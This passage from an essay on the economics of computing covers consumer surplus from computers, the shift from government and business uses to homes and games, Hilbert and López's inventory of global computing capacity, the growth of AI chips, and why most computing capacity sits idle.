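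This question became prominent in early 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a strong model with unusually little compute. Some commentators predicted that AI companies would need fewer chips, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, replied by invoking Jevons. Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, expects spending on AI compute to rise but considers the analogy a poor argument for it. He notes that most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency lowers total energy use. More efficient use of water has often raised consumption, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved money. No economic law determines whether efficiency raises or lowers total use, so the elasticity has to be measured in each market.

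Bitcoin miners burn electricity on calculations that have no other use, and earn a reward for doing so. Some computer scientists want miners to do useful work instead, such as the matrix multiplications that AI needs. The reward would then subsidise that work and lower its price. Hull and Sattath found that this could increase total electricity use. With a straight-line demand curve and electricity as the only cost, total use rises if ε at the starting price is above 1 + R, where R is the mining reward divided by what buyers already spend on the useful work. In their example, ε is 3 and R is a quarter, and electricity use rises by 20 per cent even though the wasteful calculations have stopped. With the elasticities that recent cloud studies report, electricity use would fall, but by less than the old mining used.

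### What buyers gained beyond what they paid

Spending leaves out consumer surplus, and measuring that surplus normally requires knowing the demand curve at prices nobody has charged. This is easier for computers, because their price has fallen so far that buyers have shown how much they will buy at many different prices.

In *Measuring the Spillovers from Technical Advance*, Bresnahan (1986) used this method on mainframe computers in banking, insurance and other financial services. These industries have no good measure of output, so he could not check directly whether computers made them more productive. Instead, he inferred the value of computers from how much the firms were willing to pay for them, and found a very large social gain that the computer makers did not capture.

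The area under a company's demand curve for computers measures its customers' gain only if competition forces the company to pass its savings on to them. Hitt and Brynjolfsson found evidence that this happened. Among the firms they studied, an extra dollar of computers raised output by about 87 cents a year, compared with about 9 cents for a dollar of other capital, but firms with more computers were no more profitable. For example, any bank can buy cash machines, so the machines lower every bank's costs, and competing banks pass the savings on to customers.

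They calculated the yearly gain to consumers with a formula from Bresnahan:

gain = ½(s₀ + s₁) · ln(p₀/p₁) · V

Here s₀ and s₁ are computers' share of the firms' value added in two successive years, p₀ and p₁ are the prices of computers in those years, and V is value added. From 1989 to 1990 the share rose from 2.47 to 2.91 per cent, the price index fell from 1.19 to 1.00, and value added was $862 billion. The gain is about $4 billion, close to the $4.1 billion that Hitt and Brynjolfsson report. Their figure for 1992, $7.5 billion, is probably too high, because they valued computers at 1990 prices in every year. Using each year's prices, it would be about $5.4 billion. They also note that the method assumes a fixed demand curve, and they expect it to understate the gain if demand was also growing for other reasons.

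Brynjolfsson's *The Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare* (1996) estimated the surplus for the whole American economy in four ways, with similar results. Spending on information technology generated a net value of $50 billion to $70 billion in 1987 and added about 0.3 per cent a year to economic growth. Consumers received value of about three times what the equipment cost. On a constant-elasticity demand curve, an average value of three times the price corresponds to an ε of 1.5, which matches the upper value for large firms in the table.

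Some demand curves imply that the first unit gives an infinite surplus, so estimates of households' gains have to avoid this. In *Measuring the Welfare Gain from Personal Computers*, Greenwood and Kopecky changed the model so that the first unit has a finite value and people buy no computer if the price is too high. They estimated the gain from the introduction of personal computers at 2 to 3 per cent of consumer spending, which is larger than computing's share of GDP has been in most years.

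Studies of free online services find even larger sums. ITIF's *Digital Goods Have Increased Total Consumer Welfare Across 13 Nations by Trillions* (2023) summarises research by Brynjolfsson and others on ten services, including Google Search, WhatsApp and YouTube. The research drew on more than 39,000 Facebook users. Not all of this value comes from computation, since a messaging service is worth little without other people on it. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks such figures are overblown. Equitable Growth's *How much is the Internet worth to the average American?* reports his argument that income statistics already capture much of the value indirectly, through spending on devices, internet subscriptions and advertising.

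Consumer surplus matters much more for the total value of computing than for the value of an operation. Multiplying the value by three, or by ten, makes little difference when the price fell 200-million-fold. Even if one credited computers with the entire output of the American economy in 2000, the average operation would have been worth only about a hundred times its price. In 1959 the average operation was worth at least what it cost, so average value per operation must have fallen at least two-million-fold between 1959 and 2000.

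Computer buyers gained much less in the 1980s than the fall in the price of an operation suggests. *How Much Better is Bigger, Faster & Cheaper?* estimates a cost-of-living index for mainframe buyers, which measures how much they would have to spend to be as well off as before. The index fell by about 10 to 15 per cent a year, or three-fold to five-fold over a decade, while Nordhaus's estimate of the price of a computation fell more than a hundredfold in the same decade. Part of the gap arises because his later data are mostly for personal computers, which improved faster than mainframes. The rest is consistent with buyers valuing each further increase in speed less.

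## From weapons and science to offices, homes and games

Governments bought the first electronic computers for war, the census and weather forecasting. Companies followed in the 1950s and households in the 1970s. By 2007 most of the world's computing power was used to draw pictures on screens. The capacity of the machines that did the older kinds of work had grown thousands of times over, but it was now a small fraction of the total.

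### Government machines

The American census relied on machines long before electronics. For the 1890 count, Herman Hollerith built tabulators that read punched cards, one for each person, and advanced a set of mechanical counters. Nordhaus calls the tabulator the opposite of a general-purpose computer, because it could do only one kind of job.

The University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC for the US Army and finished it at the end of 1945. It cost the Army nearly $500,000 and could do many kinds of calculation. Haigh and Ceruzzi (2021) note that people usually call it something like the first electronic, general-purpose, programmable computer. Its electronic logic worked thousands of times faster than the logic of earlier machines.

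The Army wanted ENIAC for computing firing tables, which gunners used to look up how to aim for a given range and wind. A person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to compute a shell's 60-second trajectory, and ENIAC took about 30 seconds. A full table needed about 3,000 trajectories, which would take one person 30 years of full-time work and ENIAC about 25 hours.

The war ended before ENIAC was ready, so its first large job came from the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, which was studying whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. In 1950 a group of meteorologists used ENIAC for the first computer weather forecasts. Each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute, so it had no practical use. The US Weather Bureau, the Air Force and the Navy began running regular forecasts in 1955 on a faster machine, the IBM 701.

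Government dominated early demand for computers. In 1951 the Census Bureau took the first UNIVAC, the first American computer model on general sale. The next five went to the armed forces and to laboratories working for the Atomic Energy Commission, at a price that soon passed $1 million. IBM built 19 of its 701 machines, and most went to the military, the weapons laboratories and aircraft makers. The largest project of the decade was SAGE, an air defence network that cost billions of dollars. Its centres, about two dozen in all and each with a pair of IBM computers, tracked aircraft from radar signals.

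Nobody sold firing tables or bomb calculations, so these operations earned no revenue. The only monetary evidence of their value is the price the government paid, which is a minimum because the government must have expected each operation to be worth at least that much.

### Payroll, bank accounts and airline seats

J. Lyons, a British company that ran tea shops, built its own computer and began using it in 1951 to value the output of its bakeries. In 1954 General Electric was the first ordinary business to receive a UNIVAC, which it used to run the payroll of its appliance factory in Kentucky.

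Office work of this kind has a ceiling on its value per operation, since no company will pay more for a computed payslip than it would pay clerks to write one. Nordhaus's figures for clerks and computers put that ceiling at hundreds of times the price of a computer operation in the 1950s. The size of the machines held companies back, because a firm with three payroll clerks did not have enough work for a million-dollar computer, however cheap each operation was.

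Smaller machines removed much of this obstacle. Rent for IBM's 1401, announced in 1959, started at about $2,500 a month, roughly the pay of seven or eight clerks. By the end of 1961 American customers had about 2,000 of them, a quarter of all the computers in the country, and IBM eventually installed more than 10,000. Government kept buying computers, but the market had grown so large that it could no longer be the main customer.

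Other businesses wanted computers for work that clerks could not have done in time at any wage. From 1959 Bank of America used machines that read account numbers printed on cheques in magnetic ink. In the early 1960s American Airlines and IBM built SABRE, a reservation system that let sales agents across the country see immediately whether a flight had a free seat. It cost about $40 million. IBM used what it had learned from SAGE, because both systems had to answer many distant terminals within seconds.

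Thirty years later, most computers owned by American businesses were in services. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, divides the private economy into 34 sectors. In 1991, eight of them held 88 per cent of all computer capital and produced 63 per cent of value added. The computers were highly concentrated in three service sectors.

### Calculators, personal computers, consoles and phones

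Pocket calculators were the first computing devices that households bought in large numbers. *A Craving for Calculation* (2024) describes a prototype that Jack Kilby's team at Texas Instruments completed by the end of 1966. It weighed just under three pounds and held four chips of about 1,000 transistors each. The company could make these chips only in tiny quantities because most were faulty. By 1972 manufacturing had improved, and shops were selling millions of pocket calculators.

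In the mid-1970s some calculators became programmable. *Stacks, ‘Pacs’, and User Hacks* (2019) treats these as the first "personal computers" on the market, and argues that making computers personal depended as much on recruiting and teaching users as on building hardware. Manufacturers had to work with user groups to get ordinary people programming.

Personal computers, games consoles and smartphones started at broadly similar prices. The Altair 8800 of 1975 cost about $400 as a kit, and the IBM PC of 1981 started at $1,565. Atari's games console of 1977 cost about $200, while Sony's PlayStation 3 of 2006 and Apple's first iPhone of 2007 both started at $499. The PlayStation 3's main chip could perform about 200 billion floating-point operations per second. ENIAC could perform 5,000 additions per second and cost a thousand times as much as the console, before allowing for inflation.

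If a player would pay a dollar for an hour of play, in which the chip can perform about 720 trillion operations, then a trillion operations are worth about a seventh of a cent. Buyers in the 1950s paid 76 cents, in 2006 dollars, for a million computations. An hour's entertainment for a dollar is a good bargain, but that dollar is spread over an immense number of operations.

### An inventory of the world's computers

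The most thorough count of who owned the world's computing power is Hilbert and López's *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011). It estimates the capacity of 60 technologies, nine of them used for computing, from 1986 to 2007. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (2012) describes their choices in more detail.

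For each type of device, they multiplied the number of machines by their speed. They built up each year's stock from purchases in earlier years, at the speeds of the time, because machines last for years. They used more than 1,100 sources, about 300 of them on computing. Where they had no figures for a country, they aimed for a balance between a profile for rich countries and one for the rest of the world.

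They measured speed in MIPS because the available statistics used that unit, and they consider the computing estimates less solid than those for storage and communication. Their storage estimates account for better compression software, which let a megabyte of disk hold about 60 times as much video in 2007 as in 1986. They had no data to make a similar adjustment for computing, so an instruction carried out in 2007 counts the same as one from 1986, even if a better program did more with it.

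Hilbert and López divide computers into two groups. General-purpose machines do what their users choose, and include personal computers (PCs), servers, consoles, phones and pocket calculators. Application-specific machines do a fixed job inside another product. Hilbert and López sample three kinds: microcontrollers, which run products such as microwave ovens and cars; signal processors, which convert between analogue and digital signals in devices like CD players; and GPUs, which at that time drew images on screens.

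| Year | All computing (trillion instructions per second) | General-purpose machines (trillion instructions per second) | General-purpose share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 730 | 300 | 41% |
| 1993 | 22,500 | 4,400 | 20% |
| 2000 | 1,800,000 | 290,000 | 16% |
| 2007 | 196,000,000 | 6,400,000 | 3% |

Total computing capacity grew about 270,000-fold in 21 years, and general-purpose capacity about 21,000-fold. General-purpose capacity grew fairly steadily, at about 40 per cent a year, until the early 1990s. Growth then rose to a peak of 88 per cent in 1998, during the boom in personal computers and the web.

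In 1986 microcontrollers made up slightly more than half of the computing capacity counted. GPUs exceeded them from the mid-1990s and made up about 94 per cent by 2007. That figure includes the graphics hardware that draws windows and text on office PCs, so it is not the share of computing used for games.

The fall in the general-purpose share from 41 to 3 per cent is less certain than the growth in general-purpose capacity. Hilbert and López call their list of application-specific devices the least complete part of their work, and they found it hard to convert the speed of such devices into instructions per second. A GPU applies the same few steps to thousands of pixels at once, and its instructions do not match those of an ordinary processor. If Hilbert and López overstated GPU speeds tenfold, the general-purpose share in 2007 would be about 21 per cent, which is still only half the 1986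 share.

Within the general-purpose group, the mix of machines changed almost completely.

| Device | Share in 1986 | Share in 2007 | Growth in capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculators | 41% | 0.03% | 16-fold |
| PCs | 33% | 66% | 43,000-fold |
| Servers and mainframes | 17% | 3% | 3,800-fold |
| Games consoles | 9% | 25% | 59,000-fold |
| Phones and handheld organisers | – | 6% | – |
| Supercomputers | under 0.5% | 0.3% | – |

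The growth figures are approximate because they are calculated from rounded shares and totals. A 3 per cent share could be anything from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent, so the growth in servers and mainframes could be anywhere from about 3,100-fold to 4,400-fold. PCs' share peaked at 86 per cent in 2000, before consoles and phones reduced it.

The order of the devices in Hilbert and López's chart gives supercomputers 0.3 per cent of the world's general-purpose computing capacity in 2007 and calculators 0.03 per cent. Naik's 2014 notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give these figures the other way round, so Naik must have swapped them. Hilbert and López also estimate that supercomputers did 4 per cent of the computing people actually used that year, when total use was about 9 per cent of capacity. Supercomputer use was therefore 0.36 per cent of all general-purpose capacity. With only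 0.03 per cent of capacity, supercomputers would have had to run for about 12 times as many hours as there are in a day. With 0.3 per cent, allowing for rounding, they would have had to run more or less constantly, as supercomputers do.

### Dilution and displacement

The inventory shows that older uses of computing kept growing but lost share because newer uses grew faster. Servers and mainframes, the machines of banks, airlines and government offices, fell from 17 per cent of general-purpose capacity in 1986 to 3 per cent in 2007. But 3 per cent of the 2007 total is 192,000 trillion instructions per second, about 640 times the capacity of all the world's general-purpose computers in 1986, including pocket calculators. Even the capacity of calculators grew 16-fold.

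Adding low-value operations lowers the average value of an operation without making anyone worse off. If a laboratory does a million valuable operations and a household then adds nine million worth almost nothing, the average falls by about 90 per cent, even though the laboratory loses nothing and the household gains a little.

The inventory also sets an upper limit on how much of the fall in value a change in the mix of machines can explain. Suppose servers and mainframes produced all the value of general-purpose computing, and a server instruction was worth as much in 2007 as in 1986. The average value of an instruction would then have fallen only by the ratio of the two shares, 17 to 3, or a little less than sixfold. If GPUs and microcontrollers are included and treated as worthless, the fall is about 70-fold.

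Spending per unit of capacity fell by much more. General-purpose capacity grew 21,000-fold, so even if yearly spending on these machines had risen tenfold, spending per unit of capacity would have fallen about 2,000-fold. Most of the fall must therefore have happened within each type of machine. A bank's server in 2007 ran far more instructions than its mainframe had in 1986, and each additional instruction was worth much less to the bank.

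### What the type of machine reveals

A machine's type shows roughly what its owner paid per instruction, and so the least the owner expected an instruction to be worth. An instruction costs more on a server than on a games console, but companies buy servers anyway because they need reliability, large memories and fast connections. So the work servers do is probably worth more per instruction than the work consoles do.

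A device's type does not show what it computes. In 2007 a PC might have held a trader's pricing model or a game of solitaire, and a server might have run a payroll or sent out video clips. Computing spread into low-value uses within each type of device as well as between types, and a count of devices by type misses the spread within them. Hilbert and López mention that scientists sometimes linked games consoles into clusters to use in place of a supercomputer. In 2010 the US Air Force did this with more than 1,700 PlayStation 3s, partly to process radar images, work that a count by device type would classify as gaming.

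The ranking changes when we count the computing people used instead of capacity. Hilbert and López estimate that servers and mainframes accounted for 89 per cent of the general-purpose computing in use in 1986 and 11 per cent in 2007. Calculators and home machines had a large share of capacity in 1986 but were switched off nearly all the time, so that share is a poor guide to what computing was for. The usage measure counts the hours in which people use a machine, not how hard its processor works, so it overstates the computing done by a phone whose processor is mostly idle during those hours.

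### How games paid for AI chips

A three-dimensional game must calculate the colour of every pixel on the screen many times a second. The calculation is much the same for each pixel and doesn't depend on the results for the others. A chip with hundreds of simple units working in parallel therefore does this far faster than a processor that handles one complicated task after another. Three engineers founded Nvidia in 1993 to make graphics chips, and the company competed with its rivals through the late 1990s and 2000s to sell them to gamers.

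Training a neural network also consists mostly of simple multiplications and additions that can run side by side. Until the mid-2000s, researchers using graphics chips for other work had to write their calculations as graphics operations. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers write ordinary code for its graphics chips. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, trained a network to recognise objects in photographs and won a leading competition by a wide margin. They used two Nvidia gaming cards, which had launched at about $500 each, and training took five to six days.

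Gamers paid for these chips because designing a chip costs about the same however many copies the company sells. A $1 billion design would add $20 to the price of each card if spread over 50 million cards for gamers, but $10,000 if spread over 100,000 cards for scientists. AI researchers probably could not have paid for the design work alone. In the financial year that ended in January 2016, Nvidia reported revenue of about $2.8 billion from gaming and $0.3 billion from data centres, and spent $1.3 billion on research and development. Its data-centre revenue first exceeded its gaming revenue in the middle of 2020.

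Money also came from film studios and engineers, who bought expensive graphics cards, and from governments, which bought GPUs for supercomputers. Some AI chips did not descend from gaming hardware, such as Google's TPUs, which Google designed for neural networks and could pay for out of its advertising business. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips make up over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest, so most AI compute comes from chips that descend from gaming hardware.

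In 2007, the operations in a teenager's graphics card were among the least valuable in computing, measured by what each was worth to the player. But the player's money also paid for designs that were later used for far more valuable work, and neither the card's price nor the player's consumer surplus includes that benefit.

### Counts after 2007

Hilbert and López's computing series stops in 2007. Their project lists updates for 2014 and 2017, but these cover only storage and telecommunications. Later estimates of the world's computing capacity are much cruder.

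Naik guessed in 2014 that all the world's machines, running at full capacity, could perform between 10 and 1,000 sextillion floating-point operations per second (a sextillion is 1 followed by 21 zeros). AI Impacts argues in *Global computing capacity* that the world could not have afforded that much hardware. The cheapest hardware then cost about $3 for a billion operations per second and lasted perhaps three years, or about $1 a year for each billion operations per second. At that rate, even Naik's lowest figure would have cost $10 trillion a year, about an eighth of world output.

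AI Impacts instead started from spending. It estimated that the world spent between $300 billion and $1.5 trillion on hardware in 2015, and assumed that buyers mostly got the cheapest hardware. After some adjustments, this gave a capacity of 0.2 to 1.5 sextillion operations per second at the end of 2015. The lower end is Hilbert and López's total for 2007, because AI Impacts thought capacity was unlikely to have shrunk since then. The range implies that capacity grew by at most 25 per cent a year from 2007, compared with 61 per cent for general-purpose machines and 86 per cent for the application-specific sample over the previous two decades. The AI Impacts researchers were surprised by such a sharp slowdown and could not explain it, and they have since marked the page as out of date. One weakness of the estimate is that it treats an instruction and a floating-point operation as the same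 thing.

AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) estimates that GPUs and TPUs alone had a capacity of about 4 sextillion operations per second in early 2023, probably measured at peak speed. This too is a rough estimate, based on the size of the GPU market, performance per dollar, hardware lifespan and the size of Google's data centres.

AI chips are easier to count, because a few companies design nearly all of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. It puts the total sold so far at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates the figure to January 2026 and reports that the chips need over 10 gigawatts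 of power, about twice what New York City consumes. An H100 can perform roughly a quadrillion 16-bit operations per second at peak, so together the chips could perform about 15 sextillion per second. That is about 75 times Hilbert and López's total for every computer in 2007, though the two figures count different kinds of operation.

There seems to be no published count of AI chips' share of all computing, but these figures allow a rough estimate of their share of GPUs and similar chips. Epoch AI finds that AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Working backwards from 15 million at that rate gives a stock in early 2023 equal to about 560,000 H100s, or 14 per cent of AI Impacts' total for GPUs and TPUs. If the other 86 per cent then grew by 25 per cent a year, AI chips made up about 70 per cent of the combined capacity by the end of 2025, or about 55 per cent if it grew by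 60 per cent a year.

The estimate depends heavily on the 2023 total. If the true total was three times as high and the other chips grew by a quarter a year, the AI share at the end of 2025 was only about 40 per cent. The estimate also leaves out ordinary processors and microcontrollers, and compares chips by peak speed. Even so, AI chips have probably gone from a small part of the world's graphics-type computing to roughly half or more in about three years. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and few other kinds of computing can have grown nearly as fast.

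For decades most new computing capacity went into homes and pockets, but a large part of it now belongs to a few companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The companies that own computing power are often not the ones that use it. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing from cloud companies, while much of Google's is unavailable to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, because Google rents it to other firms or uses it for its own other work.

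## Why so much capacity stands idle

Most computers are idle most of the time. Installed capacity is what the world's machines could do if they ran constantly, and their owners use only a small part of it.

### How heavily people use their machines

Hilbert and López estimated use by multiplying the capacity of each type of general-purpose machine by the hours a day that people reported using it. Between 1986 and 2007, total use was always 6 to 9 per cent of capacity. This range covers servers, phones, consoles and calculators as well as personal computers, though Naik gives it as the figure for personal computers. Total use in 2007 was about 9 per cent of capacity, so multiplying 9 per cent by a type's share of use and dividing by its share of capacity gives a rough rate of use for that type.

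| Type of machine | Share of all computing in use, 2007 | Use of its own capacity | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs | 52% | 7% | 1.7 |
| Games consoles | 20% | 7% | 1.7 |
| Phones and handheld organisers | 13% | 20% | 4.7 |
| Servers and mainframes | 11% | 33% | 8 |
| Supercomputers | 4% | about 100% | 24 |

These figures are upper limits because they ignore how much of their capacity the processors use. Hilbert and López's data on home internet connections suggest how far the figures might overstate real use. People reported being online for 1.6 hours a day, but traffic on the main networks implied that the average connection carried data at full speed for only nine minutes. If processors were used as lightly, people used less than 1 per cent of general-purpose capacity. Naik cites a guess by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that home computers use 0.1 to 1 per cent of their capacity.

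From September 1986 to January 1987, Matt Mutka and his supervisor Miron Livny measured how much desktop workstations were used at the University of Wisconsin, so their figures don't depend on people's memory. They ran a monitoring program on the machines of professors, programmers and graduate students, following eleven for the whole period and two more for part of it. *Sharing in a Privately Owned Workstation Environment* (Mutka, 1988) counts a machine as in use whenever its owner's programs took more than 0.25% of the processor, and for five minutes afterwards. Under this rule, a single keystroke made a machine count as in use for about seven minutes.

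Even by this strict test, the machines were free more than 70 per cent of the time. About half were free during the busiest hours, between two and four on weekday afternoons. In five months, the longest period when all eleven were busy lasted ten minutes. Well below 30 per cent of their processing power must have been in use, because a machine doing almost nothing could still count as busy. Two decades later, Dauenhauer (2007), in *Survey on Idle Resources Utilization*, put the unused time of desktop workstations at 50 to 70 per cent and expected it to grow as machines became faster.

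Servers are busier. Barroso and Hölzle (2007), two Google engineers, found that more than 5,000 servers spent most of a six-month period at 10 to 50 per cent of their maximum processor use. They were almost never completely idle or near full load.

The most recent official American figures come from a 2024 report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which models data centres' electricity use for the Department of Energy. According to Mercom India's *US Data Center Electricity Demand Could Triple by 2028*, the report's model assumes that use rose from 21 to 35 per cent for servers in buildings that many companies share, and from 45 per cent in 2014 to a projected 50 per cent in 2027 for those of the largest cloud companies. Data-centre owners publish very little that would confirm these assumptions.

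In *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, the economist Brad DeLong (2026) makes a rough guess that the world's computing capacity is 10 sextillion operations per second, with about half a sextillion in intensive use, so full use would give twenty times as much useful computation. But his figure for data centres and other heavily used systems is only 0.4 sextillion, while Epoch AI counts about 15 sextillion in AI chips alone. If we add those chips to his figures and assume that they run at 30 per cent of capacity, the share of the world's computing in use rises from 5 to 20 per cent, and the estimate depends mostly on AI chips.

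### Why idleness makes sense

An idle machine wastes money, but keeping it busy also costs money, mostly in people's time. The table compares the cost of an hour of computing with the hourly wage of the person using it. The 1950s figures are Nordhaus's estimates in 2006 dollars. The office computer costs $1,000, and its interest and depreciation of $200 a year are spread over all 8,760 hours of the year. In the last two rows, the user earns $30 an hour, and the GPU rents for $2 an hour.

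| Machine | Cost of an idle hour | A minute of the user's wage | Work that pays for the idle hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median computer, 1950s | $320 | 19 cents | 28 hours |
| Office computer | 2.3 cents | 50 cents | 3 seconds |
| Rented GPU | $2 | 50 cents | 4 minutes |

In the 1950s, programmers handed in their jobs on punched cards and came back hours later for the results. This made sense because an hour of the machine's time cost more than three days of theirs. Leaving an office computer idle for 16 hours overnight now costs 37 cents, less than a minute of its user's time. A scheme that found work for it every night would lose money if it delayed the user by one minute each morning.

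Cheap machines are also worth buying for rare needs. Extra capacity that costs c dollars a year is worth having if

v·h > c

where h is the number of hours a year in which the owner needs it and v is its worth in each of those hours. Suppose a faster processor adds $250 to the price of a computer, or $50 a year. For someone who earns $30 an hour, it pays for itself by saving 100 minutes of waiting a year, which is 24 seconds per working day. The extra speed can be unused for the rest of the year and still be a good purchase. If c falls by half, so does the number of busy hours that justify buying. Falling prices therefore lead people to buy capacity that they use less and less.

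For a company that serves many customers, the need for quick responses has the same effect. In the simplest model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and vary randomly in length,

average response time = time the job itself takes / (1 − u)

where u is the fraction of time the server is busy. A job that takes a tenth of a second takes 0.2 seconds on average when the server is busy half the time, one second at 90 per cent and ten seconds at 99 per cent. Barroso and Hölzle explain that an internet service running close to full load would often miss its promised response times, since a small surge in traffic or one broken machine could overwhelm it. Google's engineers also need slack so they can take machines out of service for repairs.

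Companies can't easily switch servers off at quiet times. Google, for example, spreads each service's data across many machines so that a crash loses nothing and no machine becomes a bottleneck, and every one of them has to stay available even when demand is low. Keeping them on wastes electricity as well as hardware. In 2007 even an efficient server drew about half its maximum power when doing almost nothing, and at 20 to 30 per cent load it did less than half as much work per unit of electricity as at full load.

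At home, the scarce input is the user's attention. Each extra phone, laptop or console takes up some of the same limited hours, so the others are used less on average. Even during use, the processor is mostly idle while the person reads, thinks or types, and a faster chip doesn't shorten those pauses.

Renting idle hours to strangers also brings data charges and security risks. Data has to travel to the machine and back, and Amazon's standard charge for data leaving its cloud has long been about 9 cents a gigabyte. A job that sends out 10 gigabytes an hour therefore costs 90 cents an hour in data charges, compared with a few cents for the processor. A stranger's program might also read the owner's private files, and the owner's machine might return wrong answers. DeLong adds that batteries limit what phones and laptops can do, and that security barriers keep most personal machines out of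 any worldwide pool.

### Attempts to use the spare cycles

People have tried for forty years to collect spare computing time, and someone should have profited from doing so if that time were valuable. Mutka worked on one of the earliest systems, Condor, which ran other people's jobs on a department's free workstations. When an owner came back to a machine, Condor saved the state of the job running there so it could resume on another machine. An earlier system called Butler lost the job and all its work. Condor also lowered the priority of people who had already used a lot of capacity, so one person with a huge batch of simulations could not crowd out everyone else.

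Condor worked well where people had a backlog of jobs that could wait. *A MIP is a Terrible Thing to Waste* (Kalista) reports that Purdue University used Condor to double the output of nearly 5,000 computers. But even at major research universities, machines sat idle on some nights and weekends because nobody had a job to run, even though the extra cycles were free.

Volunteer computing applied the same idea to people's home computers. In 1999 the University of California, Berkeley, launched SETI@home, which asked people to let their computers search radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. The task suited volunteers' machines unusually well because each piece of work was a download of about 350 kilobytes that kept an ordinary computer of the time busy for about ten hours, and the result was tiny. The project still sent each piece to more than one computer to catch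 errors and cheating, so a checked result took at least twice the computing. Millions of people took part without pay. In 2020 the team stopped sending out work, saying it had reached the point of diminishing returns and had analysed all the data it needed for the time being.

Folding@home uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins fold. According to Naik, it ran at about 18 quadrillion floating-point operations per second in 2014, when the fastest supercomputer performed 34 quadrillion. Even so, this was less than 0.01% of the lowest estimate of the world's computing capacity. In spring 2020, hundreds of thousands of people joined to help with Covid-19 research, but many of their computers sat idle because scientists could not prepare simulations fast enough.

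Owners gave these projects their spare cycles for free, even though they paid for the extra electricity. The resulting simulations were useful to science, but volunteers' computers could help only where someone had prepared a problem that divided into small independent pieces, each needing little data. Several companies tried paying owners for their spare cycles around 2000, and Popular Power, one of the best known, closed in 2001.

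In 2019, a researcher who had worked on clinical trials at MD Anderson Cancer Center asked why processor time isn't worth more. Around 2002, his team needed hundreds of hours of computing for a simulation, then none while they worked out what to do next, then hundreds more. They installed Condor to run jobs on idle PCs, and soon had more computing power than they needed between simulations. They couldn't think of any worthwhile, non-urgent work to use it for.

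By 2019 Amazon was renting out processors for about 2.5 cents an hour each, roughly a 300th of the American minimum wage. He thought it should be easy to find a use worth more than that, and the obvious candidate was mining cryptocurrency. A day's rent cost 60 cents, so an optimistic return of 50 per cent would bring a profit of 30 cents a day per processor, and he doubted that anyone renting at that price could earn that much.

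His answer was that computer time can be very valuable while it is the bottleneck, but loses almost all its value as soon as something else is. Suppose each round of a study takes 300 processor-hours and a week of a statistician's thinking. The study stops without the 300 hours, so they are worth a great deal, but the 301st adds nothing until the statistician has finished thinking. This explains why the team had no use for its own surplus, but not fully why nobody else wanted it. Laboratories are busy at different times, which is why scientists have built grids that share machines between universities. Much of the remaining explanation is the difficulty of moving data, trusting strangers and preparing jobs.

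### Mining as a floor price

Cryptocurrency mining seems as if it should set a minimum value for spare computing. A miner's computer guesses at solutions to a numerical puzzle, and the network pays whoever finds one, so anyone can sell computing at any hour without finding a customer. If mining earned more than its electricity cost, no processor would need to stand idle.

Competition removes this floor for ordinary computers. Running a PC hard all day instead of leaving it idle might use an extra 60 watts, which costs about 22 cents a day at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Specialised Bitcoin chips make very roughly 100,000 times as many guesses as a PC for the same electricity, and miners buy more of these chips until the reward barely covers their costs. If electricity is half of those costs, a specialised chip earns twice its electricity bill, while a PC earns about 1/50,000 of its own, or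 less than a thousandth of a cent a day. The PC's owner does better to leave it idle, so the floor is zero.

Some currencies use puzzles that resist specialised chips. Ethereum's puzzle needed a lot of memory, which suited graphics cards, and in early 2021 a good gaming card could earn several dollars a day when it would otherwise be idle. But these earnings led people to buy cards just for mining, so mining no longer used only spare capacity, and the income disappeared in 2022 when Ethereum stopped using mining. Monero's designers tried to keep ordinary processors competitive, which led criminals to hide mining programs in web pages and use visitors' machines without paying for hardware or electricity. By 2019, after a change in Monero, even this was no longer worthwhile.

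### AI chips

AI chips cost far more per hour than ordinary processors, so their owners have more reason to keep them busy, and some do. The Berkeley laboratory's latest *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes that servers training AI models run at 80 per cent of their maximum. Training suits continuous use because one job can fill thousands of chips for weeks and nobody is waiting for an immediate reply.

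For inference, running a trained model to answer users, Smith and colleagues assume utilisation of only 20 per cent in 2030, or 30 per cent in a scenario of heavier use. The laboratory's 2024 report had assumed about 40 per cent. Like any internet service, inference has to answer users within seconds, and demand rises and falls over the day. The 80 per cent figure for training and the 20 per cent figure for inference are both assumptions, and Smith and colleagues widened the training range to 75–85 per cent because reliable data are scarce.

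Measured use is much lower at companies that rent GPUs in the cloud. Cast AI, which sells software for managing cloud machines, found that the GPUs in its sample ran at 5 per cent of capacity on average, and ordinary processors at 8 per cent. TechNewsWorld's *FOMO Driving GPU Overbuying, 95% of Capacity Idle* puts the sample at 23,000 clusters, or groups of machines that run programs together. According to TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'*, the best organisation reached 49 per cent on Nvidia's H200, the successor to the H100. Cast AI has a commercial interest in finding waste, and it took its measurements before applying any of its own improvements. The figures are also a poor guide to the leading AI companies, whose training runs are far larger.

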